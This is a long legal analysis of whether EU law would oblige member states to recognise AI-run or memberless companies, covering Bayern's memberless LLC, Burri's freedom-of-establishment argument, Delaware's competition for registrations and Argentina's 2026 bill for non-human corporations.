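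Switzerland, which is not in the EU, is stricter about ownership. A Swiss corporation cannot own all its own shares, because nobody could then vote at its annual meeting. It must also have a human director. That director could stay passive and let software run the business, but the courts might hold the director liable for the software's decisions. The shareholder could promise to cover the cost of that liability.

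A Swiss foundation looks more promising because by definition it has no members. It still needs a board of trustees, normally with at least three people, and is under permanent government supervision. Its purpose must also benefit someone, so using software to run a public archive could qualify, but only keeping a program running might not.

British companies, too, must have at least one human director. The authors found the limited liability partnership more flexible, because it needs two members but no board. Both members can be companies, and they can agree that the partnership will act on a program's output. In a bolder version, both members then withdraw at the same time. No rule would end the partnership automatically, but a creditor could ask a court to wind it up. The registrar could also eventually strike it off for failing to file accounts, which members have to sign. The authors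 therefore thought keeping two members was more likely to succeed.

Britain was still a member state when the study appeared, but neither the British nor the German version offered a secure way to create a permanent memberless company. Burri's claim that member states must recognise companies created by Bayern's method depends on the method working in at least one member state.

### Which rules a member state would have to change

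Not every EU state requires a company to have a human director. According to Brensing, Cyprus and Malta allow one company to serve as the director of another. The company acting as director still needs a person to act for it, but the difference in rules means that the main legal barrier varies from state to state, as does the amendment that would remove it.

Germany's parliament could permit a company with no human in charge by amending paragraph 6 to let software serve as a director. The company would still have an owner, who could dismiss the program or rewrite the company's articles. To allow a company without members as well, parliament would need to add a rule like New York's, which lets a company continue without members for as long as its founding documents provide.

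In Cyprus or Malta, a rule like New York's might be enough by itself if no other law required a human somewhere in the chain of directors. While Britain was a member state, it could have strengthened the memberless partnership by letting someone other than a member sign its accounts, although creditors could still have asked a court to close the partnership.

Registration checks are a weaker barrier. A registry can reject an application that names a program as director where the law requires a human. But under Bayern's method, a human founder registers an ordinary company and withdraws later. The registry may never see the document that gives the software control, because American operating agreements and British partnership agreements are generally private.

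EU law against money laundering also requires companies to report their beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control them. A memberless company would have no owner to report, though its founder might count as controlling it if he or she could still alter the program. Brensing thinks these rules partly answer LoPucki's concerns. However, the rules do not directly prohibit a memberless company, and Bayern points out that a founder willing to lie could name a false member.

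A national constitution might be another obstacle. Bayern and colleagues suggest that someone in Germany could invoke human dignity to prevent software from holding rights through a company. They think judges are unlikely to rule out such rights in advance, because AI develops in small steps, none of which would obviously call for such a ruling.

### The European Parliament's "electronic persons"

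None of these devices gives the AI itself legal personality. In its 2017 resolution on civil law rules for robotics, which followed the report of May 2016, the European Parliament raised the idea that the most sophisticated autonomous robots might become "electronic persons" with their own rights and obligations. The resolution could not create this status, because the Parliament cannot pass EU legislation alone.

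Opponents, including Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant in 2017, feared that companies would use electronic persons to avoid paying for the harm their machines caused. *Algorithmic Criminal Liability in Greenwashing* (2025) reports a related objection, that an AI system has no property to pay a fine with and cannot go to prison. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) warns that people could hide behind "synthetic fronts". It adds that software can take part in commerce without legal personality, since laws on electronic transactions already recognise contracts made through it.

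Brensing, drawing on a 2020 study by Andrea Bertolini, attributes the proposal's failure to its broad scope, weak accountability safeguards, opposition from industry and lack of practical detail. On this account, the decisive objections had little to do with whether a machine can think or feel.

By contrast, the US states of Idaho and Utah have passed laws against AI personhood, according to *Legal Personhood of Potential People*. But a law that only denies personhood to AI systems might not stop Bayern's device, because the legal person is the company.

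### Brensing's pilot in Cyprus

Karsten Brensing, an independent researcher with the AGI Rights Project, proposes an arrangement that avoids both electronic personality and ownerless companies. An AI system would run the daily business of an operating company, which could own assets and make contracts. A holding company would own the operating company and serve as its director. A human would control the holding company, which could veto the AI's decisions or shut it down.

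The operating company would publish quarterly reports and have an outside audit every year. Half its net profits would go to research, legal work and political advocacy on AI governance and the possible recognition of artificial entities, so the pilot is partly a campaign. Brensing says a version based on Cypriot limited companies is under development.

The pilot would show whether banks, customers and authorities will deal with a company that an AI system runs day to day. It would not test whether a company can exist without people, since a human would remain at the top. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a similar new type of company, the "A-corp", which AI systems would run and humans would own, so that people harmed by an AI system could trace its actions to an owner.

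Brensing's arrangement may also protect that human more than it appears to. He says the holding company bears ultimate liability, but owners of limited companies do not normally have to pay their companies' debts. He answers that courts can disregard the separation between companies when someone uses it to evade legal obligations, but an injured customer would have to persuade a court to do so.

### Has any member state legislated?

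No member state appears to have passed a law that lets software serve as a company director or lets a company continue indefinitely without members. Brensing reports that no jurisdiction has legislated specifically on the formation of companies by algorithms. Several American states recognise businesses governed through blockchain software, according to Quinn. Argentina's president sent a bill on AI-operated companies to the senate in May 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* (2026). In the EU, Estonia's proposed agent code would identify what software does on a person's behalf, but would not make the software a director or a legal person.

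## Whether other member states would have to recognise an AI-run company

No court has ruled on whether a member state must recognise a company that another state has allowed software to run. The rulings on recognition involved companies run by people. The case for a duty to recognise therefore rests on legal argument, which Burri set out in 2017. His argument, which concerns companies "housing" an AI system, has four premises:

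1. The law of a member state has validly created the company.
2. The company falls within Article 54 of the treaty, so it has freedom of establishment.
3. A host state that refuses to recognise the company restricts that freedom.
4. No public interest justifies an outright refusal.

If all four are true, every other member state must recognise the company as a legal person, even if its own law would not allow such a company.

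Burri makes an exception for companies over which no human has any control. A host state might be unable to fully enforce its law, especially its criminal law, against such a company. It may therefore ensure that a natural person can answer for the company's crimes, for example by requiring the company to name that person on its letterhead or in a register. But it may not deny the company's legal personality. In his view, denying it would violate freedom of establishment, would not help to enforce the criminal law, and would in any case go further than enforcement requires.

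### Does the company validly exist at home?

In Überseering, the European Court of Justice gave little weight to the change of owners because the home state's law determines whether a company exists. By the same reasoning, a founder's withdrawal should not matter in a host state if the home state's law lets the company continue without members.

However, the host state does not have to give the company a stronger legal status than it has at home. If German law lets a memberless company exist only for a transitional period, as the prevailing opinion there holds, a French court would have to recognise it only for that period.

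An opponent might therefore win without challenging the duty to recognise. Suppose a memberless company sues a customer in Lyon. The customer could argue that the company dissolved under its home state's law when its founder withdrew, and the French judge would have to decide the point under that law. The argument might succeed if the founder had relied on a gap in the statute, as in Bayern's device. Bayern and colleagues report two arguments of this kind from German critics. One is that a permanent memberless company would let founders evade the law on foundations. The other, which Bayern and colleagues consider somewhat circular, is that a membership company must by nature have members.

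If the home state's parliament had expressly allowed memberless companies, the customer's argument would fail. A memberless company doing business abroad would therefore be much safer relying on a deliberate change in its home state's law than on a loophole.

### Does Article 54 cover a company with no members?

A company with a human owner and a program as its director should fall within the European Union's *Article 54 (ex Article 48 TEC)* (2008), which does not mention directors. A program-run company with no owner is a harder case. The article covers companies formed under civil or commercial law, cooperatives, and "other legal persons governed by public or private law". It excludes non-profit-making entities, but does not expressly require a legal person to have members.

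The closest ruling concerns family trusts. In 1992 Panico Panayi, a Cypriot living in Britain, put 40% of the shares in his holding company into four trusts for his children and other relatives. A trust has beneficiaries but no members, and in English law it has no legal personality, so its trustees act for it. When Mr Panayi decided to return to Cyprus in 2004, he appointed new trustees who lived there. Britain then taxed the trusts on the increase in the value of their shares, although they had not yet sold them. The trustees argued that this breached EU law, and the tax authority replied that a trust could not rely on the treaty freedoms.

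In *Trustees of the P Panayi Accumulation & Maintenance Settlements* (2017), the European Court of Justice held that "other legal persons" include any profit-making entity that can act in its own right under national law, whatever its legal form, and that the trusts in the case qualified. The Olsen judgment on Norwegian tax law had already accepted that "entities such as trusts" might have freedom of establishment, but Appermont (2016) asked whether it mattered that trusts generally lack legal personality. Panayi suggests that a trust does not need legal personality if national law lets it act as a unit. A memberless company should meet this condition more easily, since it would have full legal personality.

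Two parts of the Court's reasoning are less helpful to a memberless company. The Court treated each trust and its trustees as "an indivisible whole", and those trustees were people or companies with a duty to manage the assets. It also found the trusts profit-making because they had no charitable or social purpose and existed so that the beneficiaries could enjoy the profits. A memberless company has no shareholders to enjoy its profits. Its online storage business would count as profit-making if the term means trying to earn more than the company spends, but might not if it means earning money for someone's benefit. The Court did not have to choose between these meanings, because the Panayi trusts satisfied both. A founder could reduce the risk by naming someone to receive the profits without giving that person any control.

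Some software-run organisations would be excluded under either meaning. Bayern and colleagues imagine a wealthy founder who distrusts human managers and leaves money to a program that preserves data indefinitely, much as the Internet Archive does with a board and employees. If the archive is non-profit, it has no freedom of establishment under Article 54. *Some reflections on freedom of establishment of non-profit entities in the EU* argues that this exclusion is no longer justified, citing the Court's rulings on competition, capital movements and tax, and the efficiency with which non-profits can provide goods and services. The exclusion remains in the treaty, and the Council Legal Service (2025) addressed its effect in an opinion for national governments on the legal basis of a proposed directive.

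The Court may still require companies with only a registered office in the EU to show a "real and continuous link" with a member state's economy, and a company run by software might also have trouble doing this. In Panayi, the judges could locate the management of the trusts from where the trustees lived. If a company has no human managers and its program runs on servers in Virginia, a host state could argue that only its registered office is in the EU. The company might reply that its European customers provide the link.

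### Does a refusal restrict freedom of establishment?

The rulings support this part of Burri's argument best. In Überseering, the European Court of Justice held that the need to re-form under German law was enough to count as a restriction. A company with a program as its only director would be in a worse position, because it could not re-form in a state that requires a human director unless it appointed one, which would defeat the purpose of registering abroad.

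A host state that recognised the company could not easily order it to appoint a human director, because the Court rejected a similar approach in Inspire Art.

A company that sells only online may not need a branch in the host state. It would then rely on the freedom to provide services, a separate treaty right to sell across borders. The *Opinion of Advocate General* in the European Court of Justice's Panayi case explains that Article 54 also determines which companies have this right, because Article 62 extends it to services. Selling remotely would therefore not remove the doubts about companies without members.

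### Could a host state plead public policy?

A government defending its refusal to recognise an AI-run company would first have to deal with Überseering, in which the European Court of Justice listed interests that cannot justify denying a company's legal capacity. The list did not include criminal law or human dignity, so the government could argue that these might still justify a refusal. But the Court objected to the denial of capacity itself, which would be just as complete whatever reason the government gave.

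The treaty's public policy exception, which a European Commission guide lists under Article 52, might offer another defence. Germany relied on it successfully in the Omega case. Omega, a German company, ran a laser game in Bonn in which players fired at sensors, some of them on other players' jackets. In 1994 the police prohibited it from offering games in which people shot at human targets, saying that simulated killing trivialised violence and offended against fundamental values. The prohibition affected trade between member states because Omega used a British company's version of the game under a franchise agreement.

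In the ruling summarised in the European Court of Justice's *Community law does not preclude the prohibition imposed in Germany* (2004), the Court kept to its narrow reading of public policy but said a state has some discretion over when to invoke it. It accepted human dignity as a legitimate ground for the prohibition because EU law itself protects dignity. Germany did not have to show that other states shared its view of how to protect dignity. The prohibition was also proportionate because it covered only the version of the game in which players shot at people.

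A host state could use this reasoning against a company run by software. The state might argue that its constitution does not allow a machine to dismiss workers or decide who gets a loan without a human taking responsibility. That argument could succeed even if other states allowed this. But if the state let its own companies leave the same decisions to software, it would struggle to show that the foreign company threatened a fundamental interest.

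The Omega ruling also concerned an activity, while Burri's argument concerns a company's existence. The German prohibition did not affect the British supplier's legal personality, and the company Omega could still offer games without human targets. The ruling would help a state that wanted to prohibit software from dismissing workers, whichever company used it. It gives much less support to a state that refused to let a foreign company own property or sue for an unpaid bill because software ran the company.

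### Is a lack of human control a stronger ground than creditor protection?

Denmark lost Centros partly because its refusal did not match the risk to creditors. A rule aimed at companies without human control could avoid this problem, because the lack of a responsible person creates the risk. A state with such a rule would have to apply it to its own companies too.

Creditors can also protect themselves in ways that victims of crime cannot. A bank can ask for a guarantee before lending to an unfamiliar foreign company, but a pedestrian injured by a company's delivery robot had no chance to negotiate. Punishment may also fail to deter a company that has few assets and no human to imprison. A lack of human control is therefore a better reason for some restriction than protecting creditors was in Centros.

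The lack of a human defendant is not clearly a better reason for refusing recognition. Denying that the company exists would not give prosecutors a person to charge, and it could leave victims without the most obvious defendant to sue for compensation. If a narrower measure would work, such as requiring the company to name a responsible person, the refusal fails the Court's necessity test.

Under Burri's narrower measure, a human would have some control over the company if the named person could stop or change the program. If they could not, the state would be punishing someone for crimes they could neither foresee nor prevent, which would be hard to justify under many systems of criminal law. For the requirement to be fair, it would probably have to give the named person real power over the software. It would then come close to requiring a human director, and the company could rely on Inspire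 Art to challenge it.

Inspire Art raises a second difficulty. If a host state required a company to name a responsible person in its company register, it might exceed the disclosures that EU law allows, as the Netherlands did with its label for foreign companies. The duty would be easier to defend if the state imposed it through criminal or safety law and applied it to every business using the same kind of software.

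Burri's exception may also be too narrow, because it would allow special measures only where a company is free of any kind of human control. The Court's general test for restrictions has no such threshold. If a company had one shareholder who could dismiss the program but had not looked at its decisions for three years, a host state might also have good reason to require a human contact. Burri himself treats human control as a matter of degree when he calls the "measure of control" a key variable.

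A host state could not avoid these questions simply by accusing the founder of abuse, because under Centros, registering a company abroad to avoid a rule requiring human directors is not in itself abuse.

### What the rulings on marriage add

The Court has also had to decide whether a state must recognise a family status that its own law does not offer. Relu Adrian Coman, a Romanian and American citizen, married Robert Clabourn Hamilton, an American, in Brussels in 2010. When they asked about living in Romania, the authorities told them Mr Hamilton could stay for only three months, because Romanian law did not recognise same-sex marriages.

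The European Court of Justice's *Relu Adrian Coman and Others v Inspectoratul General pentru Imigrări* (2018) required Romania to recognise Mr Coman's same-sex marriage to Mr Hamilton for the "sole purpose" of giving Mr Hamilton a right of residence. Otherwise, an EU citizen's freedom of movement would vary with each state's marriage law. The Court rejected Latvia's argument that public policy and national identity could justify a refusal, because recognition did not require Romania to introduce same-sex marriage into its own law.

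The Court went further in November 2025. Two Polish citizens living in Germany had married in Berlin in 2018 and wanted the marriage entered in the Polish civil register. Poland refused because its law did not allow same-sex marriage. According to the European Court of Justice's *Citizenship of the Union* (2025), Poland had to recognise the marriage for the exercise of rights under EU law, not only for residence. Poland could choose the procedure, but because entry in the register was the only one it provided for recognising foreign marriages, it had to open the register to same-sex couples too.

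Under these rulings, a government cannot refuse to recognise a foreign status simply because its own law has no equivalent or because recognition would offend its national identity. This weakens one argument a host state might make against recognising an AI-run company. The state could recognise a company with a program as its director without having to let its own founders create one.

The comparison with marriage is weaker on whether the host state has a good reason to refuse recognition. In *Jakub Cupriak-Trojan and Mateusz Trojan v Wojewoda Mazowiecki* (2025), the European Court of Justice relied on EU citizenship, the right to private and family life, and the ban on discrimination based on sexual orientation. A company run by software has no family life. Fundamental rights might even support the host state's refusal, if it were protecting workers' dignity. A company can also injure its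 customers or leave debts unpaid, so recognising it may affect outsiders in ways that recognising a marriage does not.

In one respect, recognition is easier for companies to obtain than for couples. Both rulings concerned people who had created or strengthened a family life while exercising their right to live in another member state. Centros established that a company can open a branch in another member state without first doing any business in its home state.

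### One company in two states

Suppose state A abolishes its rule that a company must have a human director, while state B keeps the same rule. A founder living in A registers a company there, keeps all the shares and appoints a program as the only director. The company sells an AI service that tells householders how to do repairs. It opens a branch in B with four employees to handle complaints.

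On Burri's argument, B's registry must register the branch even though a domestic company with the same management would be unlawful. If a customer in B does not pay, the company can sue there. The customer may argue that the contract is void because no human director approved it, but the court must generally apply A's law to decide who can act for the company, and that law allows the program to do so.

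Recognising the company would not make A's law apply to every dispute involving it. *End of the Real Seat Theory (Sitztheorie)*, a commentary on Überseering, predicted much debate about whether full recognition would extend beyond legal capacity to other areas. Separate EU rules now cover many of those areas. The Insolvency Regulation of 2015 determines where insolvency proceedings begin, while the Rome I and Rome II Regulations determine which law applies to contracts and to non-contractual harm. The main results for the repair company would be as follows.

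| Matter | Which law applies | What this means for the company |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | State A's | B must accept the company as a legal person. |
| Directors' duties | Mainly state A's | B can add protective rules only if it can justify them. |
| Tax | Each state's own, subject to tax treaties | B can normally tax the profits of the branch. |
| Insolvency | Mainly that of the state where the company has its centre of main interests | Courts presume that this is A, but evidence may point to B. |
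| Employment | Mainly state B's for the four employees | A contract that chooses A's law cannot remove B's mandatory protection. |
| Harm to customers | Mainly state B's for customers injured there | A customer hurt while following bad advice can usually rely on B's law, including its version of the EU product liability rules. |
| AI safety | The AI Act, in both states | Registering in A gives no exemption. |

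State A's choice determines the company's legal form and internal management, but little else. If the service tells a householder in B to drill through a live cable and the householder is injured, the company's lack of a human director in A is no defence to the injury claim. B can also prosecute crimes committed on its territory.

Some of B's laws may still be harder to enforce. Suppose B makes directors personally liable when a company deducts tax from its employees' wages and fails to pay it to the state. The repair company's director is a program with no property. B can still claim the tax from the company, but if the company has no money left, B cannot recover it from the director as it could with a domestic company. Limited liability would normally protect the shareholder. B might respond by requiring financial security from every employer in a similar position, or by using insolvency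 law, which gives host states some power over companies formed elsewhere.

Recognition would become less certain if the founder later gave up the shares and left the company without members. The company would still exist in A if A's law expressly allowed this. But a court in B would then have to decide whether a company with nobody to receive its profits is "profit-making" under Article 54, and whether a named person could answer for its crimes. It could refer both questions to the Court of Justice, whose answers would bind every member state.

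## Why a state might compete for company registrations: the Delaware example

A duty to recognise AI-run companies would matter little if no member state had a reason to allow them, and one possible reason is the income from registering them. Delaware, an American state with about a million residents, has long earned much of its income by registering companies that do their business elsewhere. Legal scholars have argued for fifty years about whether this has improved Delaware's company law or made it worse. Some expect the same incentives to keep the law open to companies run by software.

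### How Delaware came to lead

An American company can register in any state, wherever its offices and customers are. Courts elsewhere apply the internal affairs rule, under which the law of the state of registration governs relations among the company, its directors and its shareholders. A firm run from Chicago can therefore choose Delaware's rules on directors' duties without opening an office there. It can also move its registration later, usually by merging into a new company set up in the new state.

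New Jersey was the first state to profit from company registrations on a large scale. In the 1890s its permissive law attracted many of the country's biggest companies. Delaware copied much of that law in 1899 and charged less. In 1913 New Jersey's governor, Woodrow Wilson, pushed through strict laws against monopolies, and companies began moving to Delaware. New Jersey soon repealed most of the new laws but never regained its lead.

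About two thirds of the largest listed American companies are registered in Delaware. The state's Court of Chancery helps explain this. Permissive rules alone can't, because any state can copy a statute, and the court is harder to copy. Its judges specialise in company disputes, decide them without a jury and give written reasons. With so many companies registered in Delaware, the court hears many disputes, and each decision makes the next easier for lawyers to predict.

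Delaware law has also become a "lingua franca" for business lawyers across the United States, according to Gelter's *Centros and Defensive Regulatory Competition* (2019). Lawyers in any state can explain it to investors. One study he cites found that venture capital funds were more likely to make a first investment in an out-of-state firm if they already knew the law that governed it. In another, business lawyers said they formed LLCs in Delaware because of its courts, its brand and their own knowledge of its law. When founders register in Delaware because investors know its law, other investors have more reason to learn it.

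### What registrations are worth

A corporation registered in Delaware pays an annual franchise tax even if it does no business in the state. This tax made up between 10.9% and 24.9% of Delaware's tax revenue from 1966 to 1996, according to figures from Yale law professor Roberta Romano cited in *Where Do Firms Incorporate?* (Becht, Mayer and Wagner, 2007).

Delaware's franchise tax brought in $1.32 billion in the 2025 fiscal year and an estimated $1.33 billion in 2026, according to Delaware Public Media's *May DEFAC* (2026). The state's official forecasters, DEFAC (2026), expected total revenue of about $7.0 billion for 2026, so the tax would make up about 19% of it. This share is only roughly comparable with Romano's figures, because the total includes non-tax income such as lottery receipts.

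LLCs and partnerships pay a separate annual tax. This tax, registration fees and the franchise tax together make up about 30% of the state's general fund, according to the Caesar Rodney Institute, a Delaware think tank. Registrations also create work for lawyers, accountants and firms that handle company paperwork, all of whom pay tax in Delaware. The state also keeps unclaimed property held by its companies, such as uncashed cheques. Spotlight Delaware's *Civics 101 Special Series* (2026) estimates that indirect revenue of this kind exceeds $1 billion a year and that the total is close to $3 billion.

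These sums matter because Delaware is small. The franchise tax alone comes to more than $1,200 per resident. In Germany, the same total would come to about $16 per resident.

### A race to the bottom or to the top?

William Cary, a former chairman of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, argued in 1974 that Delaware was leading a race to the bottom. A company's managers usually decide where it registers, so a state that depends on franchise tax has a reason to please them, for example by making it harder for shareholders to sue. Cary wanted Congress to set minimum standards for every state.

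Ralph Winter replied in 1977 that if Delaware allowed managers to enrich themselves, investors would pay less for shares in Delaware companies. Raising money would then cost those companies more, and a buyer could take them over cheaply and dismiss the managers. Managers who wanted to keep their jobs would therefore register their companies elsewhere. Romano supported this view with studies of share prices, which generally did not fall when companies announced a move to Delaware. She also saw the state's dependence on franchise tax as an advantage, because it gives the government a strong reason to keep its company law up to date.

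In 1992 Lucian Bebchuk, a law professor at Harvard, argued that whether competition between states improves company law depends on the rule. Investors can take account of a rule that affects the value of their shares, so competition may improve it. But a rule that shifts costs to outsiders, such as creditors or accident victims, may make the shares more valuable by harming them, and competition then rewards the state for adopting a bad rule.

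There is some evidence that founders choose law with outsiders in mind. Jens Dammann and Matthias Schündeln, whose work Gelter summarises, found that private companies are more likely to register in another state if courts in the state where they are based readily make owners pay a company's debts. The finding is hard to interpret because American courts do not always apply the law of the state of registration to this question, so some of these founders may have gained no protection by registering elsewhere.

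Marcel Kahan and Ehud Kamar questioned in 2002 whether states were competing for companies. They found that most states earned little from companies based elsewhere and made hardly any effort to attract them. Nevada was a partial exception, advertising how hard it was to hold owners liable there and its reluctance to share information with the federal tax authority. On this view, Delaware leads mainly because no other state has seriously challenged it.

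### Delaware's 2025 amendments and the companies that left

Texas and Nevada have since begun competing with Delaware for registrations. In January 2024 Delaware's Court of Chancery cancelled a pay package worth about $56 billion for Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive. Tesla's shareholders voted that June to move the company's registration to Texas, which opened a specialist business court a few months later. Dropbox and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz chose Nevada in 2025. Texas also began letting listed companies require shareholders to own up to 3% of the shares before suing directors on the company's behalf.

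Delaware responded in March 2025 with a law, SB 21, that makes it easier for a company to do business with its controlling shareholder. Such a deal is now generally safe from challenge if either independent directors or the other shareholders approve it, whereas the courts had required both approvals. Both are still required if the controlling shareholder is buying out everyone else. The law also narrowed the definition of a controlling shareholder and limited the internal documents that investors can demand.

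Cary's followers can point out that Delaware weakened shareholders' protection soon after powerful founders threatened to leave. Winter's followers can reply that the old rules had become unpredictable, and that investors can still pay less for shares in companies under the new ones. Share prices may not quickly show which side is right, because few large companies have moved and other news also affects their shares.

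Delaware's register has kept growing. In 2025 the state gained more than 130,000 LLCs and limited partnerships and 24,000 corporations, according to WHYY's *Delaware officials present updated corporate franchise numbers*. But the departure of large companies, which pay far more tax, barely shows in these totals. An LLC pays $400 a year, while the largest listed corporations have paid up to $250,000, so it takes 625 new LLCs to replace the tax from one corporation that paid the maximum.

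Revenue is a better guide. Franchise tax revenue grew by about 1% in the 2026 fiscal year, less than inflation, and the Caesar Rodney Institute reports a forecast of no growth through 2028. Delaware raised the charge from $300 to $400 in May 2026, and a state that feared losing its small companies would probably not have increased their tax by a third. So far, the competition seems to be mainly over companies with a powerful founder or controlling shareholder, and Delaware has lost some of these but kept its lead.

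### Would competition keep the law open to AI-run companies?

Shawn Bayern, who devised the memberless LLC, thought that legislatures could easily amend their laws if they disliked such companies. In *Algorithmic Entities*, Lynn LoPucki, a law professor then at UCLA, argues that competition for registrations makes such an amendment practically impossible. He says that a legislature will hesitate to make its companies less attractive to buyers or to appear hostile to business, and that if it acts anyway, founders who want a company run by software will register in another state or country.

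An existing company could leave too. LoPucki examined the law in eight places, including Germany, India and the Cayman Islands, and found that all except China and Japan offered at least one way for a company to move its registration in and out. A ban would therefore have little effect until nearly every government had adopted it. He concludes that states are racing towards no meaningful regulation, rather than to the top or the bottom.

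LoPucki's main evidence concerns anonymous companies. The United States and 36 other members of the Financial Action Task Force, an international body that combats money laundering, had agreed that authorities should be able to find out who controls a company. But a bill to require this in the United States had been before Congress for nearly ten years and, according to one forecast, had a 1% chance of passing. LoPucki also cites an experiment in which researchers sent 7,462 requests for anonymous companies to registration firms in 181 countries. Almost half of the firms did not ask for proper identification.

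Later events both weaken and support LoPucki's argument. Congress passed a law on company ownership in January 2021, despite the poor forecast, which showed that a federal legislature can impose a rule on every competing state at once. But in March 2025 the US Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from reporting their owners. The EU had already required its members to collect such information, as he notes. Competition among states is therefore a weaker obstacle where a legislature above them is able and willing to act.

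Kahan and Kamar's work suggests another reply to LoPucki. If most states earn almost nothing from outside companies, they lose almost nothing by banning those run by software. Idaho and Utah, for example, were willing to legislate against AI personhood. The reply answers LoPucki's claim that legislatures will be reluctant to pass such bans, but not his claim that founders will go elsewhere, since they need only one permissive state.

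How much a state could earn is also uncertain. Delaware still requires corporate directors to be human, which suggests either that competition does not remove every restriction or that few customers have asked for this change. Even Delaware's draft law on AI companies provides for supervised trials rather than an end to regulation.

Bebchuk's distinction supports LoPucki's concern about what would happen if demand did appear. Winter's argument depends on investors who can refuse to buy shares. A memberless company has no shareholders, and a private company with one owner has no share price, so market pressure gives the state of registration little reason to protect outsiders the software might harm.

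LoPucki accepts that other governments could act against a company's assets in their territory, or make compliance with their rules a condition of doing business, but says they have rarely done so and generally defer to the law of the state of registration. Under the EU treaties, member states have less choice than American states about whether to defer when the company comes from another member state.

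### Argentina's bill for companies without people

Argentina's government has openly tried to compete for AI companies. In May 2026 it sent Congress a bill to replace the country's 1972 company law. According to The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026), the bill would create a "non-human corporation" that AI agents or robots could run, with or without human shareholders. The government presented the bill alongside promises of low company tax and no regulation of AI itself, hoping to attract technology investment.

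The bill kept several roles for people. Its most autonomous form was a decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, which runs through rules recorded on a blockchain. A DAO would need:

- a human legal representative, for any act that requires a person's signature;
- a human promoter, with unlimited liability for the organisation's obligations at formation;
- a human compliance officer, wherever the rules against money laundering apply.

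A director who configured or supervised an AI system would also remain answerable for what it did. The promoter's liability may give limited protection, because the debts that matter most could arise years after formation, from decisions the promoter did not make.

President Javier Milei compared the plan to the Dutch East India Company, an early joint-stock company. The historian Yuval Noah Harari answered that the company had burned down the port of Jayakarta in 1619 and then ruled the region as a private empire from Batavia, and he warned that Buenos Aires could become a "new Batavia". He also objected that removing an accountable human creates the gap in liability that company law exists to prevent. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, wrote that AI agents deserve no more legal standing than a laptop.

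Milei replied that a defined legal category would make AI-run businesses easier to regulate, because the authorities would have a named company to pursue. This is a reasonable answer to Suleyman, since a company can be a legal person without anyone claiming that its software deserves rights. It is a weaker answer to Harari, because a named company is useful to an injured customer only if it has assets or insurance.

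Federico Sturzenegger, the minister for deregulation, defended the bill in the senate in June, saying there was no reason to think such companies would be less safe (Ybarra, 2026, *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas*). The bill then stalled, and the committee debate restarted only in August (Ybarra, 2026, *Senado*).

By 20 August the government had agreed to change it. El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026) reports that Patricia Bullrich, who leads the governing party's senators, promised that a human or legal person would have to be responsible for every automated company. The newspaper concluded that this ruled out companies with no human participation, but whether it does depends on the final wording, because a "legal person" can be another company. Unless the law required a human behind that company, a founder could put one automated company in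 charge of another.

In late September the news agency EFE quoted experts who called the plan a "laboratory of artificial impunity" (Pessarini, 2026, *Milei y su plan de crear un “laboratorio de impunidad artificial”*). The proposal was still a bill on 2 October, when the news site AgendAR discussed it. The site's editor thought it reflected some politicians' fascination with technology more than a real business opportunity (Abel, 2026, *Milei y el proyecto para crear empresas dirigidas por IA*). Argentina's experience so far only partly fits LoPucki's prediction. The government tried to attract business by removing the requirement for human control, but domestic criticism made it retreat before any company had registered.

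### Why an Argentine company would have no right of establishment in the EU

Even if Argentina passed the original bill, its companies would not gain freedom of establishment in the EU, because Article 54 covers only companies formed under a member state's law. A German court could therefore apply the real seat rule to an Argentine company run from Munich.

*Algorithmic Entities* points out that a company from outside the EU can acquire the right by moving its registration to a member state, but this would not help much here. Even a company from another member state must meet the receiving state's rules on formation, so an Argentine company that re-registered in Germany would have to appoint a human director and give up the feature that made Argentine law attractive.

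The Argentine company could also form a European subsidiary, which would have freedom of establishment regardless of who owned it. The subsidiary would again need directors who met local legal requirements. Even in Cyprus or Malta, where the Argentine parent might serve as director, a human would have to act on the parent's behalf.

American companies may have a stronger claim to recognition in Germany than Argentine ones. According to LoPucki, a 1954 treaty between Germany and the United States probably gives Delaware companies much the same right to recognition there as companies from the EU. If Delaware adopted its draft law on AI companies, Germany might have to consider recognising companies formed under it, even if no member state had changed its own law. Because the treaty is bilateral, it would not bind the other 26 member states.

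### What a European government could gain

A member state that wanted to become the Delaware of AI could not collect the same tax. Becht and colleagues explain that EU law prohibits American-style franchise taxes, citing a 1969 directive on taxes on raising capital. A 2008 directive replaced it and kept the prohibition. States may not tax a company for registering or for other formalities it must complete before doing business, though they may charge fees.

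The Court of Justice interpreted this prohibition strictly in Ponente Carni (1993), holding that it covered an annual Italian charge for being on the company register unless the charge was a fee based on the cost of the service. A government can therefore recover what its register costs to run but cannot make the register a major source of income.

A state can lawfully charge ordinary company tax, but it would not earn much this way from companies that have only a registered office there. Such a company may owe most of its tax where people manage it or where it does business. To earn more, the state of registration would need to attract some of the companies' real activity as well.

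The remaining benefits are less direct. Local lawyers, accountants and registration agents would get work, and the government would collect tax on their earnings. A state might also hope, as Argentina's government does, that a reputation for welcoming new technology would attract investment. These benefits are uncertain if the companies are run by software. A company with no employees rents little office space, and its software might prepare many of the documents that a local accountant would otherwise charge for.

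Romano argued that registration income is too small a part of a national budget to make a national government as responsive to companies as Delaware is. His argument is more convincing for Germany or France than for Malta, which has fewer residents than Delaware. In a country that small, a few thousand well-paid jobs in company services would matter to the economy, and the firms providing them would have influence with the government.

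The state of registration could also bear little of the harm its companies cause. If most of an AI-run company's customers live elsewhere, so will most of the people it injures or fails to pay. A small state could therefore decide that even modest gains were worth having, although a scandal at one of its companies could damage its reputation. Governments may also change their company law to stop their own founders from registering abroad, a reason that doesn't depend on income from foreign companies.

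## What founders and governments did after the Centros ruling

British company law already required almost no starting capital when the Court of Justice decided Centros in 1999, though Britain had not designed the law to attract foreigners. The ruling let founders elsewhere in the EU use it. Researchers have since counted the companies these founders registered and tracked how other governments reacted. Their findings show in some detail how one member state's company law can affect the rest.

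### Counting the companies that went to Britain

Becht and colleagues examined 2.38 million limited companies registered in Britain between 1997 and 2006. The British register does not show where a company does business, so they inferred this from where its directors lived. They counted a company as German if most of its directors lived in Germany, then repeated the count requiring all of them to live there. Such a company might still have had a working office in Britain, for example as the subsidiary of a German firm, so they also checked whether at least 100 companies used its address, which would suggest a mailbox.

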